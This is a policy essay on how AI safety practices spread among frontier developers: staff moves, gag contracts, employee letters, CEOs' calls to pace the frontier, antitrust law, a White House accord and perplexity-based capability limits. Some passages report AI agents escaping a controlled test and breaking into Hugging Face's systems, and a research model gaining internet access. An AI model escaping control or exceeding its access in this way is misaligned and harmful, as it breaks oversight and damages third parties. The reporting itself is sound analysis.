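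But Leike took a research agenda to Anthropic, not a rule about when to hold back a model. OpenAI had neglected that agenda before he left. It had promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got anywhere near that much and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said the problems began in the team's earliest days. Leike's departure therefore looks more like a result of OpenAI's neglect than a cause of it. After he left, OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining 25 or so members, and Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development.

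John Schulman said he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and not because OpenAI had failed to support him, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he was leaving for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Nobody has publicly credited him with bringing a safety practice to Anthropic, and six months there would have given him little time to do it.

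Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, into a job that deals directly with dangerous capabilities. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He was at Anthropic only briefly. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026) reports that he joined its technical staff in May 2025, after almost three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. He may have known the reasoning behind Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, since he was there while Holden Karnofsky was pushing to rewrite it and left three weeks before the new version took effect.

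If OpenAI started publishing regular reports on the risks of its internal models, as Anthropic now does, the idea could have come from Scandinaro or from California's reporting requirements. The post he took over has been unstable. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of it in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later gave it up to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to the newsletter Obsolete. When a job changes hands this often, the company may lose as much knowledge as each new person brings.

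### Which way people go

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

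A ratio of this kind can reflect a company's size as well as its appeal. If it compares the number of people who moved, then

flow ratio = (*N*₁ × *p*₁) / (*N*₂ × *p*₂),

where *N* is each company's number of engineers and *p* is the chance that one of them moves to the other company in a given year. Suppose that OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic. Even if all of them were equally likely to switch, three would join Anthropic for every one who left it for OpenAI. An 8 to 1 ratio would then mean that an engineer at OpenAI was about 2.7 times as likely to switch, not eight times. SignalFire itself considers part of the imbalance normal, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. SignalFire (2026) covers hiring at the leading developers but gives no new ratios between them.

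More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026.

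These ratios also depend on definitions. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times as fast as they were losing people. Zeki relies on public information and leaves out managers and executives, who have the most power to change a policy. Neither SignalFire's nor Zeki's published ratios separate safety staff from everyone else. Many of the most prominent movers are known for making AI more capable. One is John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins and left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026.

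Still, both sources show that Anthropic attracts many people from its rivals and loses few. Staff can easily bring practices into Anthropic, but relatively few people leave after working under its safety framework, which was the first to be published.

### The candidates who say no

Dario Amodei describes a way for Anthropic's practices to reach competitors without anyone leaving Anthropic. In a November 2026 essay, he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said so.

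Adopting a safety practice to attract staff makes economic sense if the practice is cheap. Lazzaro reported in 2024 that experienced researchers were getting pay packages of up to $10 million. If a company loses ten candidates a year because it lacks the practice, and would have to offer each of them another $2 million to win them over, it should be willing to spend up to $20 million a year on the practice. That would easily pay for writing a safety framework, but it is far less than the cost of delaying a flagship model for six months. Candidates also can't choose a company for a practice they don't know about, and few are likely to ask about internal audit.

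If Amodei is right, practices that are visible and easy to adopt should spread, while burdensome or obscure ones should not. The safety frameworks roughly fit this pattern. But the Seoul deadline explains when most companies published them, and any company would rather copy something easy, whether or not he is right.

Amodei does not say what X was in any particular case or which company responded. "More interested" could mean anything from a recruiter's question to a new policy. Better evidence would be a competitor's recruiting records in which several candidates gave the same reason for turning it down, followed by an internal proposal that mentioned them. It would also help if companies that seldom compete with Anthropic for staff, such as Naver, showed no interest in X at the time. Embedded evaluators are a poor example, because Altman matched Amodei's pledge the same day, before any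 candidate could have turned OpenAI down over it.

No competitor is known to have confirmed the story. Other people's accounts support only its first half, that safety practices help Anthropic recruit. Lazzaro argued this in 2024, largely on the basis of Leike's move, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic has agreed that the Responsible Scaling Policy played some part in hiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates might cite a safety practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, misleading competitors about how much it matters. Candidates may also be more comfortable mentioning safety than money. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic appealed to people partly because they offered the chance to own stock before a public listing.

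Amodei has a strong interest in the claim because it supports what he calls the "Race to the Top", the theory that a careful company at the frontier can draw others up to its standards. Anthropic has long used it to justify building a technology it considers dangerous. If competitors ignored its example, Anthropic would mainly be adding another fast company to the race. Amodei is unusually well placed to hear what candidates say, so his account deserves some weight, but he is more likely to remember the competitors that responded than the ones that did nothing.

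Anthropic's conduct suggests that the need to recruit gives developers only a limited incentive to keep burdensome safety practices. The company withdrew its promise to pause even though the promise had helped it attract people who cared about safety. It was still the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026, although about half of that year came before the withdrawal.

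### Contracts that keep people quiet

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. According to Kahn, OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose that equity. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and would change its paperwork.

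Under those terms, former employees could still join Anthropic and use their skills there, but it was risky for them to explain in public why a safeguard had failed or who had broken a promise, which other companies and regulators would want to know. Because they could not mention the clause either, outsiders could not tell which of them were content and which were afraid to speak. The threat could discourage people from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out.

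A non-compete clause delays a move by barring someone from working for a rival for a set period. Fortune's 2025 report describes AI companies as using strict ones. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, enforces almost none of them. British courts uphold those they find reasonable, so the clauses matter more in London, where Google DeepMind is based. A year's wait would barely change someone's views on when to delay a model, but it might leave much of their knowledge about testing a particular model out of date.

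Nolan recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had also begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months and had made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. When fewer such findings are published, people who change jobs become a more important source of them, if their confidentiality agreements let them talk.

Those agreements restrict current employees too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI called this a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Both could be right.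 News of the dismissals came less than three weeks after Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Staff who saw colleagues fired over unofficial contact will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even through approved channels.

### When safety staff gather in one company

A researcher who moves between developers may strengthen safety at the new employer while weakening it at the old one. In August 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the dangers of very advanced AI. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left besides Leike and Sutskever.

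OpenAI continued to lose safety leaders. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his staff to other work. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Its former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned that July, within days of the news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, among the departures. Several OpenAI employees had joined Anthropic by July, according to *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026), though not all of those named here did.

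Gathering safety staff in one company helps when they are too few to have influence anywhere, but does harm when there are already enough of them to have influence in several companies. Suppose a company keeps an expensive safeguard only if at least 100 employees would fight for it. Two companies have 120 such employees each, so both keep the safeguard. If 40 of them move from one company to the other, one has 160 and still keeps it, while the other has 80 and drops it. The industry then has one fewer safeguard but the same number of concerned employees. If each company had started with 60, neither would have had the safeguard, and the same move would have given one of them enough people to introduce it.

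Leike's experience fits the more hopeful version, since he could do little at OpenAI without computing power. It is harder to know whether OpenAI as a whole has fallen below some critical number, because departures make the news more often than new hires do. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year, so it may employ more safety researchers now than before the resignations.

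It is also hard to tell whether a reorganisation helps or hurts safety. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such change in less than two years. A spokesperson argued that the company needs to understand a model's abilities to make good safety decisions, and its possible dangers to make good research decisions (IT Home, 2026). Safety staff who work closely with researchers may well find problems sooner, but their boss is now also responsible for making the models more capable.

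Anthropic hires people from independent organisations as well as from competitors. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design Claude's character. Karnofsky had also moved from funder to developer, by way of a research institute. Each hire of this kind gives Anthropic another specialist but leaves fewer people who could judge the company from outside.

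### More than a thousand signatures

Employees can also try to spread a practice without changing jobs. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen their own restrictions, in effect asking them to stand by Anthropic's position.

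*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had signatories from more companies. They warned that AI developers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

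The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The later figure equals about 6% of the number of researchers and engineers Zeki tracks, though the two groups only partly overlap.

Many signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Leike signed, as did Schulman, by then chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Since Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, the letter can hardly count as pressure from staff on management there.

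Shared alarm over the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, may explain part of the response. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a week is a short time to write a joint statement and gather more than a thousand names across rival companies, so the organisers had probably begun before the disclosure.

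Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Granovetter's model assumes that people already have such knowledge. A researcher who privately wanted a slower pace could now see that hundreds of people at competing companies were at least open to it. But signing required little commitment, and nobody who signed promised to refuse any work if the government did nothing.

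In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's response that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help governments coordinate, but it would not enable them to control the pace of development.

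On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged after his post, and again when chief executives called for a slowdown a few days later. The July letter may have made those calls easier by showing the executives how many of their own staff would support them. But Amodei had signed it himself, so at Anthropic it may have recorded a view the leadership already held.

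## How four rival leaders endorsed a slower pace in one day

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind each said publicly that AI development should slow down. More than a thousand employees had asked for help with pacing in July, but these four leaders had far more power to bring it about. They compete fiercely and rarely agree. If contact between leaders spreads safety practices, this episode is one of the most likely places to find evidence of it.

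### Nine hours on a Saturday

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence in US Eastern time. At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. About an hour later Elon Musk quoted the essay on X and added, "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

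Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, although he had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Altman made a more tangible sacrifice, saying in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own public offering in November.

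The essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to what Amodei calls "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to take the first step, which was the only one anyone committed to. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but they don't slow it down, and no pace had been agreed. By the evening, none of the four companies had promised to delay the training or release of any particular model.

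### Had they talked beforehand?

The leaders had probably been in touch. On Friday, the day before the essay, Fortune's editor-in-chief asked Altman why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan. Altman answered, "I think that will happen," but declined to "pre-announce private discussions" that he thought the group should share at some point (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Three days after the essay, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were privately discussing a new body to set industry-wide safety standards.

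The companies also had an older channel for working together. In 2023, CNN reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to develop best practices for AI safety. By April 2026, three of them were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that extracted results from their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Such copying is as much a commercial concern as a safety one, but the response shows that these competitors could work together when they wanted to.

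They are less likely to have planned the Saturday together. Altman had spoken of something they would share as a group, but they published four separate posts over nine hours with no common text. Hassabis's remark about the details would be odd if he had already negotiated them. Musk, the first to respond, does not appear among the parties to the reported talks on a safety body.

The timing does show that the essay mattered. Suppose that each of the other three leaders was going to endorse a slowdown on some day in the next 60, and chose the day without regard to Amodei or to one another. The chance that all three would pick the day of his essay is

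(1/60)³ = 1/216,000.

Even if that month's news had led all four leaders to speak in the same week, the chance of them choosing the same day by coincidence would be only 1 in 343. So Amodei's essay almost certainly determined when they spoke. It may not have changed their views, because leaders who already agreed with him would also have responded that day.

Altman clearly held much of this position before the essay appeared. In the Friday interview he said OpenAI could not push "much further on capabilities" without more progress on monitoring and alignment. Oreskovic also cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff earlier that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with other developers, though he wasn't sure they would all agree. Days before the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a long post supporting international rules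 on "when and how development should slow or stop", according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written the previous Sunday that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

Amodei's essay cannot have caused any of this, although a private conversation with him could have. The shared wording doesn't show whether one did, because "pace the frontier" came from the employees' public letter in July, which Amodei had signed.

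The convergence goes back at least to January, when AI leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos said it would probably be better for everyone if they slowed down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In the five weeks to mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a detailed statement of their views, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their prescriptions "remarkably similar". Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. Peers noted in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised the idea. This suggests that the leaders had been influencing one another in public for months, or had reached similar conclusions for similar reasons.

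### What had alarmed all of them

Amodei gave two reasons for writing when he did. The first was that AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI since roughly the summer, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that neither company knew at first. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Anthropic had had milder incidents, and he urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

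More reasons for a slower pace emerged in early September. On the 3rd, OpenAI launched its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" moments after the company admitted that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor. The following week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, linked the leaders' statements to Coxon's resignation the same afternoon.

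Pressure from Congress gave the leaders a more self-interested motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away when Berkowitz wrote, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep it in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies had anticipated this. Ten days before the essay, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) described them as pushing for industry-led standards and more coordination on pace while governments scrutinised the hacking incidents.

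OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. In August it found that Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, tightened its safety practices and paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. That month Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip". Less than a month later, Amodei called for a slower pace. He may have been following OpenAI's example, or OpenAI may have reacted first because it had the worst incident.

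Meta and Nvidia were exposed to the same events, but their chief executives did not join in. Each leader's existing views therefore explain who joined better than the shared events do. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had spent the summer calling for common rules, while Mark Zuckerberg had told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others were discussing. The essay seems to have given people who already agreed a reason to say so on the same day, but it did not persuade anyone known to have disagreed.

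### The objections

Zuckerberg argued that each company should make sure its own models are safe. He said developers already had the incentive to do this because they face "significant liability" for harm, and that each could set whatever pace it needed. His argument is strongest for harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford to pay for. It is much weaker for a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the developer's assets, because the developer can't lose more than it has.

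Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further and told reporters "we don't need any new laws". He thinks companies should pace themselves until they are confident the market will welcome what they release. Nvidia sells the chips the developers train their models on, so a slower pace could reduce its sales, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but insisted that "a handful of entities" could not control the process and that other countries and academics had to be involved. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely but objected to treating models as if they were people. He said this made the risks worse, and he thought Anthropic was doing it with Claude.

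David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made the sharpest challenge. Late that Saturday he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to their advantage. When he and Amodei had argued about this in August, Amodei answered that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down, as Fortune (2026) reported.

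Sacks's dare was awkward for Anthropic, which seven months earlier had withdrawn its promise to pause alone. But refusing it wouldn't prove bad faith, because a company that believes a slowdown works only if everyone joins would refuse, just like one that wanted rules to hold back its competitors. The content of the rules is better evidence of a company's motives. A licence that only a giant company could afford would favour the incumbents, whereas a waiting period for only the most capable models would mainly hold back the companies that proposed it.

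President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said any slowdown would help only China. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve American dominance. China had its own plans to regulate AI through duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. But according to Berkowitz, nobody there was having similar doubts about the pace.

Amodei conceded much of the point about China. He wrote that the lead of American companies limits how far democratic countries can slow down, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. A little algebra shows how tight this limit is. Suppose that American developers are *L* months ahead, and that they slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed while Chinese developers carry on at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so it lasts for

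*T* = *L* / (1 − *s*)

months. During that time the Americans make *sT* months' worth of normal progress. The extra time they have gained is therefore

*T* − *sT* = *L*.

If American developers had a lead of eight months, a figure invented for illustration, they could work at half speed for 16 months or at three-quarters speed for 32 before China caught up. Either way they would gain eight months, spread over a longer period if the slowdown were gentler.

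Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. On this calculation, the United States would need a lead of at least that length, or China would have to slow down as well. That makes the third step of his plan much more important than its place at the end of the list suggests. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from the outputs of American models, as the American companies complain, slower American releases would slow them down too, and the gain would be larger.

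### What competitors may agree to

Oreskovic notes that AI executives had previously said a coordinated slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaking antitrust law. Amodei wrote in the essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release fewer models, or to hold back better ones, a court could well treat the agreement as a restriction on output.

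Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. It held that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. Two developers who said that racing each other was unsafe would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

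Antitrust authorities also have good reason to be suspicious of competitors who cooperate on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint programme on pollution controls to ensure that none introduced the equipment before the others. The carmakers settled. A safety body run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could slow the spread of safety practices in the same way if its members quietly agreed that nobody would adopt an expensive safeguard first.

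Competitors can still do several things without permission. Each may slow down on its own, even in response to a rival's slowdown, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. For that reason, Altman's public reply to Amodei's public pledge looks fairly safe, while private talks about release dates would be much riskier. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all. They can usually share safety research and develop technical standards. If they register a joint research venture with the government, a 1984 federal law reduces the damages they risk.

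For an actual agreement on pace, the companies would want official approval. The weakest form is a letter from the Justice Department saying it does not intend to sue. States and customers could still sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence in antitrust cases. The government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress could go further and exempt an agreement on pace from antitrust law altogether, or set the pace itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

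All of these routes depend on a government that wants a slowdown. In September 2026 the president had just called the reasons for one a hoax, so the obstacle was political as much as legal. The antitrust ban on agreeing to slow down together also gives developers a convenient excuse, since the law has never prevented any of them from doing so alone.

### An accord that six companies could sign

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as taking part in the meeting.

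The signatories promised safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board supervision for their most advanced models, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* confirms that the accord, described at the time as "morally binding", creates no legal obligations. The White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

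Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, yet he spoke in favour of the accord at the White House and said the companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. He did not have to change his mind to support it, because the accord covers how a company checks its models and not how fast it builds them, which is close to what he had argued for all along. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

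More companies could agree because the accord required less of them. It may still be progress for Meta, which had made no public pledge like Anthropic's to admit evaluators, because it calls for independent audits. It could have the opposite effect on OpenAI, which judged its embedded evaluators against the accord rather than Altman's stronger pledge. A common standard can lead a company that has promised more to do less, if meeting the standard becomes an acceptable substitute for keeping the promise.

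The White House had obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders test their models before release and to protect the models' weights from theft. Four of the seven announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. The 2023 commitments focused on what companies should do with a model, while the 2026 accord gives more attention to who inside and outside the company should check that they have done it. Neither included a limit on speed or had legal force.

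Such promises are easiest to enforce when outsiders can see whether a company has kept them. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments never published a full safety framework, although anyone could see it was missing. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a board really scrutinises its company's audits.

### From a slower pace to a measured one

Altman has said that progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nearly everyone who endorsed pacing could accept this standard because it's almost impossible to break. Nobody outside a company knows how fast it could have gone, and the company itself can only guess. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the recent past. Anthropic could meet Altman's standard by slowing down by a quarter from that speed, and it would still be improving them one and a half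 times as fast as before.

The table separates the events of that autumn by whether they set a pace and whom they committed.

| Date | Event | Limit on pace | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Four leaders endorse a slowdown | None | Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised to admit evaluators |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | A full stop until 1 October | OpenAI |
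| 29 September | White House Accord | None | The signatories, without legal force |
| November | Amodei outlines legislation | A waiting period between generations of models | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose capability limits | A ceiling that rises as safeguards improve | Nobody, unless developers agree |

Of these, only OpenAI's pause stopped any training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed eleven days later, with its frontier training cut off from the live internet. The pause came eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, but OpenAI had its own reason to stop, and nothing suggests that it waited for a competitor to do the same. The pause weakens the claim that no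 developer can slow down alone. However, an eleven-day stop sets a developer back far less than a year-long one, and OpenAI could expect to keep its position among competitors.

Amodei's second essay, in November, proposes a law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

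A waiting period is easy to check, because it requires only a calendar and a definition of a "much stronger" model. If a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and can't begin the next until the last is available to help, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days and cut the pace by a third. A 60-day wait would cut it by a quarter. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers can do some work without the newest model, and those that already spend two months on testing would lose little by waiting two months. Developers could also release a series of modest improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger", so the definition would need as much care as the number of days.

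On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity to measure ability, which was Pachocki's idea.

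Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. At 1 in 5, its perplexity is 5. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because developers already calculate it, it doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, and it keeps improving gradually after a model has answered every question on an ordinary benchmark.

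Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way. OpenAI had found it necessary to pause this kind of training in August. A limit meant to keep AI under control could therefore shift effort into the training that had most worried its proposer.

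By early December, the two companies agreed that there should be a limit but disagreed about what to measure. Kaplan's reply was still more practical than the posts of 12 September. OpenAI had proposed a specific metric. Within four days, its main competitor had applied it to its own models, published the results and explained what was wrong with the metric, and neither company had needed the government's permission.

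## What nuclear operators and chemical makers achieved by policing themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic could criticise each other's standards, but neither could inspect the other. After disasters in their industries, American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up a body to spread safety practices. The nuclear operators let theirs inspect every plant, and their safety record improved greatly. The chemical makers accepted one another's claims without inspection for about fifteen years, and the companies that joined the scheme did no better on pollution than those that hadn't.

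### Inspected by their peers

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve drained cooling water from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. Staff there had caught the problem in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

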